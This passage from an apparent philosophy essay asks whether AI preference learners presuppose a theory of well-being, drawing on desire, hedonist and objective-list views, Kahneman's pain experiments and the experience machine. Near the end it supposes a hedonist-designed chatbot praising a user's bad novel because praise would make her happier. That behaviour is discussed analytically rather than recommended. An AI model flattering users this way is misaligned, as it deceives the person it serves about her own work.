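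The man who counts grass would still count it, and by Railton's definition counting is good for him if his fully informed self would want him to want it. Railton largely accepts such results. He thinks that some people may need unappetising things in order to flourish, and that it is better to call a philistine desire unaesthetic than to deny that satisfying it could ever be good for anyone. Griffin is less willing to accept these results. Once we exclude the grass counter by requiring proper appreciation of the object, we may as well list the objects worth appreciating, which gives us an objective-list theory.

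If a designer describes the error-free Alice only by its settings (k = 0, α very large, p accurate), someone can always ask why Alice should care what that program would do. The designer could instead pick the settings because they make Alice a good judge of what is good for her, but would then need an idea of Alice's good before picking them.

A further complication is that Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want this. The informed want is then closer to a reliable sign of Lonnie's good than to its source. Harsanyi's addict seems to think in the same way. He asks whether he would be better off without his habit, and his informed preference follows from his answer.

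A designer could take the same attitude to her learner. She might want it because she thinks that people who know the facts and think clearly are usually good judges of their own interests. That is an evidential claim. Fumagalli reserves the name "preference satisfaction theory" for the constitutive claim that satisfying the preferences is what makes a person better off. The designer would write the same program and get the same 0.59 whichever claim she accepted, so to show that she holds an informed-desire theory in the constitutive sense, one would have to ask her why she wants Alice to reach the café.

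## The case that the assumptions say nothing about what is good for a person

Suppose someone asks the designer why she wants Alice to reach the café. She can answer without mentioning the informed-desire theory. She may believe that people usually know what is good for them, whatever their good turns out to be. She may think that Alice should be the one to decide where she eats lunch. Or she may say that her system serves what people want, including much that has nothing to do with their own good. She can give any of these answers and still treat some choices as mistakes. Philosophers and economists have defended all three positions, mostly in arguments about how governments should judge the effects of their policies.

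### Preferences as evidence

Cost-benefit analysis measures what a policy does for people by what they would pay for it. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) admit that this seems to rest on a mistaken theory of well-being. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for her. Hausman (2012) argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that correcting people's preferences first does not solve the problem, because well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones.

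Hausman and McPherson argue that economists can use preferences as evidence of well-being without having a theory of well-being. A person's preferences reliably indicate what is good for her, provided that she is concerned with her own interests and is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can both accept this, much as people who disagree about what heat is can read the same thermometer.

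A designer could say the same about her reward function. She would then correct for false beliefs to get better evidence, just as a doctor repeats a blurred X-ray.

The first condition seems easy to meet for the customer who orders a salad and then takes a doughnut, since she is buying her own lunch. It could still fail if a colleague is selling the doughnuts for charity, because her choice may then reveal more about her generosity than about her interests. The second condition is harder to meet, because she may know that doughnuts make her sluggish and still be a poor judge either when she orders in advance or when she is at the counter. In Model A, impatience distorts her choice at the counter, so the advance order is the reliable indicator. The choice at the counter is the reliable one in Model B, because a weak imagination distorts the advance order.

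The designer therefore can't use the conditions to find out which choice was the mistake. She has to choose between the models before she can say when the customer was a good judge.

Hersch (2015) raises a more general difficulty in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* To check whether someone is a good judge of her own good, one needs a standard for her good, and economists who stay agnostic about well-being have given up the obvious one, a theory of well-being. Hausman answers that they can rely on platitudes that nearly everyone accepts, whatever theory they hold, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. These platitudes are enough to show that someone who drinks arsenic believing it is lemonade has not judged well. They don't help much when someone is choosing between a doughnut she would enjoy more and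 a salad that would leave her less sluggish in the afternoon.

Hersch suggests a charitable reading on which economists use the platitudes for calibration. They use cases that the platitudes clearly settle to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, then trust people's choices in similar situations that the platitudes don't settle. A designer could do the same. If a customer reliably avoids food that makes her ill when she orders in advance but not when she is hungry, the designer could give more weight to her advance orders.

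Even so, Hersch argues, the same platitudes would support other measures, including life satisfaction surveys, diaries of people's feelings and life expectancy figures. A government's choice of measure matters only when the measures disagree, and the evidential account then gives no reason to follow preferences in particular. Sarch (2015) likewise thinks that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence available. Fumagalli adds that the account covers rather few cases, and cites Hausman's admission that people often fail to meet all the conditions at once.

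Critics can also point to how the finished system behaves. Suppose the designer is certain that the customer, fully informed, prefers the doughnut. She starts with no opinion about which lunch is better for the customer, and she thinks such preferences pick out the better option four times in five, so the odds that the doughnut is better are 4 to 1. Then she sees the customer's diary of how she feels each afternoon, and it favours the salad. Say a diary is six times as likely to favour the salad when the salad is better for the customer as when the doughnut is, and that its errors are unrelated to those in her preferences. The odds fall to 4 to 6, and the designer should switch to the salad. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim would ignore the diary, because on that view the informed preference has already settled what is good for the customer.

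A learner whose only data are a person's choices cannot detect that a high-scoring outcome is bad for her, so it pursues the score exactly as it would if her good consisted in satisfying her preferences.

This is a fair criticism of many systems, but it doesn't show what their designers believe. A thermostat acts on its reading, and nobody concludes that its maker thinks temperature consists in a reading. A designer who regards preferences only as evidence of what is good for a person does, however, have a reason to add an independent check, such as health records or a diary, and to make the system more cautious where she doubts that the two conditions hold. If she does neither, her view makes no difference to the customer. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its earlier behaviour is not such a check, because the raters' preferences could be a poor guide to anyone's good even if the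 reward model captured them perfectly.

### Deference without a theory of well-being

One can also defer to a person's wishes without treating them as evidence of anything. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes an ideal shared by most economists, which is to judge how a policy affects people by those people's own views of what is good for them, or of what they want, rather than by someone else's. An economist might hold this ideal because of a claim about well-being, either that people's desires or preferences constitute their good or that they are the best evidence of it.

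But Thoma uses "welfare" more broadly, for whatever measure an evaluator uses to take account of a policy's effects on individuals. An economist can then have other grounds for deferring to people's preferences. She may want to respect their autonomy, or to stay neutral between different ideas of a good life. She may also believe, with the social contract tradition, that the rules people live under must be justifiable to each of them. The economist Robert Sugden, who belongs to this tradition, holds that each citizen must be shown that a proposal serves her interests as she sees them. An economist who defers out of respect for autonomy, or to stay neutral, can still think that people are wrong about what is good for them.

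The difference between these grounds and a theory of well-being would show up if we had a perfect well-being meter. A customer might have all the facts, think carefully and still want the doughnut, while the meter showed that the salad would be better for her. A designer who had been using preferences as evidence would now follow the meter. A designer who defers out of respect would still let the customer have the doughnut, but might tell her the reading. An informed-desire theorist would say that a perfect meter could never give that reading. Since nobody has such a meter, all three might have written the same preference learner.

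Deference can explain why a system should follow people's choices, but it is harder to see how it could justify overruling them, as the assistants built on Models A and B both do. *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (Hausman, 2022) makes a similar point about economics. Economists used to let individuals determine what made them better or worse off, but the findings of behavioural economics undermine this simple deference. If the customer wants the salad on Monday and the doughnut on Tuesday, a designer can't defer to both wishes.

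Thoma proposes deferring to people's ends but not always to their choice of means. A cafeteria customer wants her food to be tasty, healthy and cheap, but she doesn't work out which snack best serves those wants until she has to choose. She can get this wrong by her own standards. In one of Thoma's examples, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over the mince pie because she doesn't know that it contains no meat. Someone who gives her the pie helps her get what she wants without imposing any idea of a good life on her.

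This justifies correcting false beliefs, but impatience is harder, as it was for Brandt's test of facts and logic. Under Model A, the customer gives the afternoon half weight. That could be a poor way of pursuing her ends or part of the ends themselves, and the distinction between ends and means doesn't determine which description is right. A designer who sets k to zero therefore needs a further reason, which may well be that she thinks impatience is bad for people. If the designer appeals to justifiability, she must also be able to explain her decision to the customer. The customer might not accept that her salad was cancelled because she is bad at imagining doughnuts, even if that is true.

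### Wanting things that do not concern oneself

The designer can still answer that her system serves what people want, whether or not it is good for them. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, gave the classic reason for distinguishing what people want from what is good for them. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, your concern for the victims is sympathy, and you are better off when the torture stops. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel personally worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. When a person acts on a commitment, what she chooses may not be what makes her best off.

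Sen complained that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her views about what ought to happen and her actual behaviour. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). A reward function is also a single ordering, with numbers attached, so the complaint applies to anyone who treats it as representing all four.

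Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, directed the argument about self-sacrifice, which Brandt took up, against theories that already correct for ignorance. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, quotes the central case. A father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but his only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he arranges his own death to look like an accident. The sons get their education and lead happy lives. Because the father chose freely and knew what he was doing, these theories imply that he did what was best for himself. But most people would say that he gave up his own good for his sons.

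In a well-known example from Derek Parfit, I talk to a stranger on a train and come to want her to recover from her illness. We never meet again, and she recovers without my hearing of it. Her recovery doesn't seem to make my life go better. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, uses the case to introduce the scope problem, which is that many sensible desires seem to have nothing to do with the well-being of the person who has them. He distinguishes this from the problem of worthless desires, such as the wish to count blades of grass. Some philosophers exclude worthless desires by counting only informed and rational ones, but that doesn't solve the scope problem, because an informed and rational person can want a stranger to get well. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, makes the same point about harm, saying that a perfectly rational person may prefer to suffer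 something in another's place.

Even a preference learner that removed every mistake would therefore produce a reward function that included the stranger's recovery and the sons' education. A hedonist would not count the stranger's recovery as good for me, because it gives me no pleasure. It is unlikely to be on an objective list either, because it is not an achievement or a friendship of mine. Some desire theorists accept that it benefits me, but most would rather exclude it.

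The gap is even wider for chatbots, because paid raters who compare two answers are usually not choosing for themselves. When a rater picks between two replies to a stranger's question about a tenancy dispute, her choice doesn't affect her own life. She may be judging which reply would help the tenant, which is more accurate, or which better fits her instructions. Hausman and McPherson's first condition fails here, so her picks are not evidence about her own well-being. They could be evidence about the tenant's, if she is trying to serve him and judges his interests well. But raters may also prefer a polite refusal when someone asks how to open a neighbour's safe, and that refusal protects the neighbour. A reward model fitted to such picks mixes the interests of users, the interests of third parties and general standards of good answers.

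Researchers seldom say which of these they are aiming for. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI systems with human values, chosen largely by citation count. Most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. So many used language models in place of human raters that Smart and colleagues added a question to their scoring scheme about whether anyone had consulted actual people. These results make it unlikely that most researchers have deliberately adopted the informed-desire theory. They are consistent with the claim that the assumptions imply nothing about well-being, but also with researchers taking a view of well-being without noticing.

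### Attempts to keep only the self-regarding wants

An informed-desire theorist can try to save her reading by removing from the reward function any wants that don't concern the person herself. Overvold's filter keeps only desires for things that require the person to be alive, so it excludes the sons' education and the stranger's recovery. But it keeps a desire to do one's duty, even when doing it is ruinous, because a person must be alive to do her duty. Heathwood objects that the filter also excludes too much. If what I want most tonight is for my team to win, and they win, then at least one thing has gone well for me, even though their winning doesn't require me to be alive.

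Barrett proposes a different filter, which counts only what a person wants for her own sake. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds for whose sake the person has it. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and these desires differ even if they are equally strong. On this proposal the stranger's recovery does not benefit me, because I want it for her sake, but my own child's recovery may, because I want it partly for my own sake.

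Critics may say that this is circular, because wanting something for my own sake is just wanting it as something good for me. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake without wanting it as something good for that person. A parent may want a dissolute son to become a better man, for the son's sake, while admitting that virtue would leave him worse off. A harder case is a person who, for his own sake and for no reason, wants a stranger to recover. Barrett is unsure about this case but suggests treating the desire as worthless, like the wish to have exactly 92 friends, and he leaves the problem of worthless desires to others.

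Even if the filter works in philosophy, a preference learner could hardly apply it. Two fathers who want the award equally, one for his daughter's sake and one for his own, may drive to the same rehearsals and pay for the same lessons. A learner that watches them would need another assumption to tell them apart.

Fanciullo's distinction between genuine and behavioural preferences raises a similar difficulty. Genuine preferences reflect what attracts or repels a person, while behavioural preferences take account of everything that moves her to act. Someone who loathes the dentist but goes anyway has a behavioural preference for going and a genuine preference for staying at home. Fanciullo connects choice with behavioural preferences and well-being with genuine ones. Preference learners work from choices, so they most directly infer behavioural preferences.

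Heathwood thinks desire theorists can allow for self-sacrifice without any filter if they compare lives by adding up the desires satisfied and frustrated within each, rather than by asking which life the person prefers. For example, if the father dies, the one great desire he satisfies might count for 100. If he lives, each of his remaining 30 years might bring a net 10, and his regret about the college might subtract 60 in all, for a total of 240. He could know all this and prefer to die even though he would be worse off, so his death could be a self-sacrifice. The stranger on the train is still a problem, because the sum includes my desire for her recovery.

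Preference learners also don't estimate Heathwood's sum. A learner would infer from the father's choice that the first life has the higher reward. To calculate the sum, it would have to predict what the father would want in each life, including things he doesn't want yet.

How much this weakens the informed-desire reading depends on the system. People choose most of their lunches and routes for their own benefit, so those choices contain few wants about other people that could be confused with the person's own good. For a chatbot trained on raters' picks, the reading fails from the start. An assistant that handles someone's money or correspondence is an intermediate case, because the same decisions serve both the user's interests and other people's. The fourth step of the argument for the reading was that the system promotes whatever scores highest, as the person's good. The designer of such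 an assistant can accept that it promotes whatever scores highest without accepting that it does so as the person's good. The designer is then helping users do what they want, as a secretary or a solicitor does.

### The planner as a psychological hypothesis

A designer might also say that her assumptions about error are just psychology. Whether people discount the future hyperbolically is a factual question, and a psychologist can study it without taking a view on the good life. Behaviour alone cannot pick out the right planner, but this doesn't by itself make the choice of planner a moral one. Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same observations, and they look for other kinds of data to help them do so.

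Such data exist. Fumagalli mentions eye-tracking, which can show whether people looked at all the options, and factual questions with checkable answers, which can show whether they understood the choice. If the customer never looked at the salads, her choice of a doughnut is little evidence of how she compares the two. If she says that doughnuts contain no sugar, she has a false belief that a learner should allow for. Such data could even help us choose between Models A and B, which differ over how unpleasant the afternoon is. Suppose the customer rated the eating and the afternoon on a single scale as she experienced them. If she rated the afternoon nearly as bad as the eating was good, that would favour Model A.

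It would do so only if we assume that the customer's ratings measure what the reward function is supposed to contain. A hedonist would find this assumption natural. Someone who thinks the customer also values being the kind of person who eats salad would want to know more before accepting it. Thoma remarks that clear evidence of which choices are mistakes is hard to get without talking to the person, and Fumagalli grants that attempts to reconstruct informed preferences typically depend on evaluative assumptions about welfare.

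Sugden's objection, as Thoma reports it, raises doubts about whether calling a choice a mistake is a psychological finding. He discusses shoppers who take whatever food is at eye level. Psychologists explain that the food's position draws shoppers' attention to some of its features more than others. The explanation is the same whether a shopper takes the fruit or the chocolate. It does not rely on a hidden capacity for consistent choice that attention has disrupted, so psychologists need not suppose that one exists.

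The two models of the lunch can be read in the same way. Their predictions about what the customer does at the counter and a day ahead are psychology, but the values "without distortion" go beyond it. A psychologist could accept every prediction of Model A, including the half weight on later discomfort, and still see no use for the undistorted values. More data might convince her that the half weight is real, but she could leave it to someone else to decide whether to take it out before determining what the customer values.

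The designer has to pick out mistakes herself, and once she uses her planner to do so, it is more than a psychological hypothesis. But this doesn't commit her to a view about what is good for anyone. A woman who means to send £50 to a flood appeal and mistypes the account number has made a mistake by the standard of her own aims. An assistant that corrects the number helps her do what she set out to do, even though it leaves her £50 poorer.

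## The case that the assumptions fit hedonism or an objective list equally well

The assistant that corrects a mistyped account number judges errors by what the donor was trying to do. Someone with a theory of well-being can judge them by the theory instead. She writes a reward function that scores each outcome by how good it is for the person, then looks for a planner that, combined with that reward function, produces the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that one exists. Whatever the theory, each choice of a lower-scoring option then counts as a mistake.

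The theorem doesn't guarantee a psychologically plausible planner, which both hedonists and objective-list theorists need. Hedonists can draw on several decades of experiments for theirs.

### Adding up moments

Economists use "utility" for the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which is also roughly what a preference learner estimates. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility and contrast it with experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a shock whenever he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he doesn't mind which one he uses. A learner trained on his choices would give the two toasters the same score.

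To measure experienced utility, researchers ask people how they feel at each moment, on a scale with a neutral point at zero. They then need a rule for combining the ratings. Kahneman and colleagues propose three conditions on the total for an episode:

- Adding a stretch of neutral feeling leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

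They prove that a ranking of episodes meets these conditions exactly when it follows a sum over time, in which each rating first becomes a value, with neutral at zero. If equal steps on the scale mean equal differences in feeling, the ratings can go into the sum as they are:

total = rating × duration, added up over every stretch of the episode

The argument depends mostly on the third condition, which would be false of activities. For example, whether a strenuous walk is a better way to spend the afternoon than reading a book depends on whether one played tennis all morning. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the tennis affects how the walk feels, so the ratings already reflect it. *Back to Kahneman*, a later discussion of their theory, argues that this requires ratings that capture every relevant aspect of a moment, and episodes that are independent of any others they might be combined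 with. Such episodes may be hard to find.

A hedonist adds up pleasures and pains regardless of when they occur. This gives the hedonist a direct reason to set the discount rate k to zero in a learner like that of Evans and colleagues, because an hour of discomfort next week will feel as bad as an hour of it now. Brandt's test of facts and logic provided no such reason. On discounting, then, hedonism fits the preference learner better than some versions of the informed-desire theory do.

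Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that their analysis applies where a "separate value judgment" has made experience the relevant standard, and that this does not cover all human outcomes. Their analysis therefore does not commit them to hedonism about well-being.

### Choosing the longer trial

Healthy people also choose options that feel worse. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C without telling them. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. Half did the short trial first and half the long one. In both trials, they turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The students expected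 a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

The long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one and added more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat it. In a second run without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial. Among the 21 students in the first run whose discomfort fell by two points or more as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

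A learner using the comparison formula would infer from the 22 choices that the long trial is better by about 0.8. A hedonist who fixes the reward function as the sum of the ratings must rank the short trial higher, so she needs a planner that explains the 22 choices as errors. The experimenters supply one: people seem to judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, pay little attention to its length, and repeat whichever episode they remember as less bad. The 21 students' discomfort fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on average in the last half-minute of the long trial. If 8.5 was the worst moment in both trials, the average of worst and last is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one.

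This peak-end rule has support outside the cold-water experiment. In a Toronto hospital study that Kahneman and colleagues reported in 1997, patients having a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the whole procedure. The later judgements correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the procedure's length, although lengths varied a great deal. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half, who remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. But the episodes in all these studies were short, the subjects were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain.

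Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned anything that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the experimenters doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to stay in the water. An informed-desire theorist can probably agree, because in related experiments, people who compared written descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side nearly always chose the short one.

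Patients are a harder case for an informed-desire theorist. Few would consent in advance to an extra minute of pain whose only benefit was a better memory of the procedure, but those who have been through both versions would tend to choose the longer one again. People usually think you know something better from going through it than from reading a description, so it is unclear which preference is the informed one. The experimenters leave open which should have authority. A hedonist doesn't have to decide, because the extra minute hurts, though she might approve of it if the better memory made patients more willing to return for a check-up that spared them worse pain later.

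The students' choices do not show that the sum of moments is the right reward function. Someone could hold that the quality of the memory matters instead, in which case most of the students chose correctly and we can model the planner without any error. Kahneman himself later gave remembered experience more importance. As with Models A and B, both reward functions fit what the students did.

### The lunch, rated as it happens

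Suppose the customer carries a device that asks her how she feels. She gives the doughnut +10 while she is eating it and the afternoon that follows −3. The salad gets +4, and afterwards she feels neutral. (These are ratings at a moment, whereas the harms of 8 and 4 in Models A and B were totals.)

The rule multiplies each rating by its duration. If each lunch takes ten minutes to eat and the sluggishness lasts an hour, the doughnut scores 10×10 − 3×60 = −80 and the salad 4×10 = 40, so on a hedonist's reward function her mistake was taking the doughnut. The two lunches score the same if the sluggishness lasts 20 minutes. If each stretch counted equally regardless of duration, the doughnut would score 10 − 3 = 7 and the salad 4, and her mistake would be ordering the salad the day before.

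Hedonism therefore doesn't favour Model A or Model B in advance. It does tell the designer what to measure, which neither model did.

The customer's memory may not help her much. By the peak-end rule, with the afternoon counted as the end of each episode, she would remember the doughnut as (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5 and the salad as (4 + 0)/2 = 2. She would remember the doughnut as better however long the sluggishness lasted. This extrapolates from experiments that never mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Kahneman and colleagues extrapolate similarly when they suggest that people who don't regret their addictions may be giving too little weight to how long the bad periods last.

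People also mispredict their feelings. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yoghurt or music would change over a week of repeated exposure. Gilbert and Ebert studied photography students choosing which of their prints to keep. Most wanted the chance to change their minds, but those who had it liked their prints less. Wei and Hsee (2023) note in *Future–present relationship insensitivity* that earlier research has generally found people short-sighted when trading joy now against pain later, though they also discuss the opposite tendency. A hedonist can build any of these errors into a planner, much as Evans and colleagues built in temptation.

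### How often people choose what they expect to make them happier

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, a hedonist could learn from their choices and correct only their expectations. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this on 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national sample of American adults, and Cornell University students. They described pairs of options and asked participants which one they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most participants answered both questions, and their two answers matched 83 per cent of the time on average.

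The mismatches mostly went in one direction. One question offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed about six. Among the Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness, 23 per cent thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. When the choice was between following an interest and a more practical career, 35 per cent expected to be happier following the interest but chose the practical career. When it was between an apple and an orange, only 5 per cent of answers failed to match. Predicted happiness seems to be a better guide to choices about food than to choices about careers.

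The Cornell students also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life. Their own happiness predicted their choices best, with a coefficient of 0.46 when all twelve aspects were in the equation. Sense of purpose followed at 0.12, then family happiness and control over one's life at 0.08 each. Social status also helped predict their choices.

Benjamin and colleagues observe that economists usually let choice define welfare, while psychologists often equate welfare with how people feel and have treated mismatches between choice and predicted happiness as mistakes. Both interpretations fit the same survey answers. A hedonist must agree with the psychologists, at least when people predict their happiness correctly, although only 7 per cent of the students said that any mismatches in their own answers were mistakes.

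Those choices were hypothetical. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital residencies. The trade-offs in those rankings, such as between prestige and other features, differed substantially from those in the students' predictions of their own well-being. Knowledge at Wharton's *Happiness Isn't Everything* explains the study by saying that people often knowingly pass up the option that would please them most for something else they care about.

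Feelings are also hard to combine. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, point out that hunger, anger and elation don't come with a common unit, and that the principle that adds them up is not itself a feeling. In an experiment on sharing money, they asked participants what mental states they expected from each option, then used the participants' choices to estimate how much each state mattered. The resulting ranking differed from rankings by happiness or by satisfaction. This method weights feelings by people's choices, so it lies somewhere between hedonism and a desire theory.

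Bernheim and colleagues also show that choosing can change how an option feels. Their example is Norma, who splits a sum of money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty if she kept it all. She secretly wishes someone else would decide and give her everything. A learner that observes only Norma's choices will infer that she likes equal splits. Asking her to choose whether somebody else should decide does not help, because she would feel responsible for that choice too.

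### A list with fixed weights

An objective-list theorist can build a learner in the same way, with more items in the reward function. She might write it as

r = enjoyment + w × health,

where w is a weight she picks herself. Take the lunches with enjoyment totals of 7 and 4, and suppose the salad is also worth 2 units of health and the doughnut none. The doughnut then scores 7 and the salad 4 + 2w, so the salad is better whenever w is above 1.5.

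A learner that estimated w from behaviour would use how often the customer takes the doughnut, which in the pooled data was about 57 per cent of the time. That rate implies a gap of 0.3 between the doughnut and the salad. Since the gap is 3 − 2w, w comes out at about 1.35 and the doughnut is slightly better. The objective-list theorist may think that health matters more than that and set w to 3. The salad then scores 10 and the doughnut 7, so every doughnut is a mistake. To match the 57 per cent, the theorist says that the customer gives health only 45 per cent of its proper weight. This failing is believable and no stranger than giving half weight to the afternoon.

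When the Cornell students' answers were pooled across ten scenarios, the estimated coefficient on health was 0.00, though it was 0.18 in a choice between socialising and sleep. A learner that took its weights from the pooled answers would give health a weight of zero, but an objective-list theorist would say that health was good for the students anyway.

Some researchers now want developers to aim explicitly for flourishing. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that AI safety work has concentrated on preventing harm and says too little about what AI systems should do for people. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their account of flourishing comes from psychology and covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. They note that training on human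 comparisons works the same way whatever people prefer, and that those preferences may not match a fuller idea of flourishing.

Their suggestions include selecting training data with flourishing in mind, changing the training objectives and adding new tests. They also mention an existing method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. Developers currently use these principles mainly to prevent harm, but they could also add virtues. A designer could use this method to give knowledge or friendship weight in a chatbot's training without asking raters to prefer them.

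It is less clear that *Positive Alignment* rests on an objective-list theory. Life satisfaction, one of the items on its list, is a person's own verdict on her life. Laukkonen and colleagues also warn that a system with hidden ideas about the good life could become paternalistic, so they want users to decide what it aims at. Some users might choose a system that follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term goals. Suppose a user, after careful thought, tells the system to stop encouraging him to see his friends. According to an objective-list theory, friendship is still good for him. The proposed system would presumably stop, which makes it closer to deference, or to an informed-desire theory, with a list as the starting point.

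### What each theory counts as a mistake

| | Informed desire | Hedonism | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice is a mistake when | she would choose differently if informed and reasoning well | another option would bring a better balance of pleasure over pain | another option would bring more of the listed goods, as weighted |
| Data the learner needs | choices, with evidence about her beliefs, attention and self-control | ratings of her feelings and how long they last, under each option | measures of health, knowledge, friendship and so on, and weights for them |
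| What would show that a choice was not a mistake | she learns the facts, thinks it over and chooses the same again | the other option turns out to feel worse overall | the other option does not improve her health or knowledge after all |
| What would count against the theory | people who knowingly sacrifice themselves, or who want to count grass | a pleasant life that consists entirely of illusions | someone who has every listed good and cares about none of them |

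Hedonists' verdicts are the easiest to check in everyday cases, since the customer can eat each lunch on a different day and rate how she feels. But nobody can eat both lunches on the same day or live both careers. An informed-desire theorist must rely on what someone would choose in conditions that may never arise. Objective-list theorists can measure most of their items, but no measurement of the customer would show that w should be 3. The cases in the last row test the theories themselves, so more data about one customer would not settle them.

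### Whether such a learner still learns values

Critics can object that a system with a fixed reward function no longer learns what anyone values. Once the designer has set w to 3, the system can use the customer's choices only to measure how far she falls short of maximizing that reward. Under hedonism, the system does learn something about her, but from her ratings, so she could keep choosing salads without changing their score.

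Hedonists and objective-list theorists can reply that informed-desire learners also rely on a standard from outside the observed behavior. The designer corrects for impatience, noise and false beliefs because of her own idea of good reasoning. Nothing in Alice's walk to the doughnut shop requires those corrections.

The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that a learner can infer values directly from behaviour. But the designer of an informed-desire learner supplies only a way of correcting choices, and what is left after correction still comes from the person. The designer of a hedonist or fixed-list learner also decides what counts as good for the person. Imagine two customers who feel the same after every meal and are equally healthy. Both know all the facts, and after long reflection one still chooses salads and the other doughnuts. An informed-desire learner gives them different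 reward functions, whereas a hedonist learner and a fixed-list learner each give both customers the same one.

In practice the gap is narrower, because ratings are scarce. A hedonist who has no ratings for the noodle shop can use the customer's choices as evidence of how much the customer expects to enjoy the noodles, then correct for errors of prediction and memory. The 83 per cent average suggests that this evidence would be fairly good for small choices. The hedonist might run almost the same program as Evans and colleagues, with U standing for pleasure. An objective-list theorist could fix the items on the list and let people's choices set the weights. The objection is strongest against a designer who fixes both the items and the weights.

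### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974, separates hedonism from informed desire more sharply than the lunch example does. The machine gives people any experience they like. Suppose Alice can plug into it for life, and everything inside will seem real to her. She learns exactly how it works, trusts it completely, thinks about it for a month and declines. Her beliefs are accurate, she isn't giving in to temptation and she would decline again tomorrow, so a learner like that of Evans and colleagues has no errors to correct for and infers that she prefers life outside.

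If Alice would rate her waking hours at 9 inside the machine and 5 outside, a hedonist has to say that she is making an enormous mistake by refusing to enter. The hedonist also needs a planner that explains the mistake. Perhaps Alice can't quite believe that the machine won't break down. Perhaps she finds the thought of being plugged in unpleasant and takes this as a sign of how it would feel. Or she may favour the life she already has. A researcher could look into this last possibility by asking people to imagine that they have been in the machine all along and may now leave. If most would stay, attachment to the familiar probably explains part of the refusal. That result should also trouble an informed-desire theorist, because it would mean that fully informed people want different things depending on where they start.

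If Alice still declines after every error of this kind has been ruled out, the hedonist can maintain that Alice is mistaken, but can cite only her lower total of pleasure. The hedonist's disagreement with the informed-desire theorist is then no longer about Alice's psychology. An objective-list theorist will probably agree with Alice's decision, because the machine offers no real friendships or achievements. He would say the same about an equally well-informed neighbour who was eager to plug in, whereas an informed-desire theorist would have to conclude that the machine was good for her.

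Benjamin and colleagues note that such thought experiments are extreme and use a broader idea of happiness than surveys measure. They asked some of the Cornell students a milder question, whether they would rather be born in 1950 or 1990. Most preferred 1990 and also expected to be happier if born then. Of those who preferred one year but expected to be happier in the other, most chose 1990. A hedonist who accepts the students' predictions has to count that choice as a mistake too.

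AI assistants face small versions of the experience machine. A woman who has written a bad novel asks a chatbot whether it is good. She wants an honest answer, but praise would make her happier for as long as she believed it. An informed-desire learner that has inferred her wish for honesty would favour criticism, whereas a hedonist's learner would favour praise unless it expected her to find out that the novel is bad. The hedonist can reply that she usually will find out, when publishers reject the book, but this reply fails if she writes only for her own pleasure and never shows the book to anyone else.

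## Is removing a person's errors the same as asking what she would want if informed?

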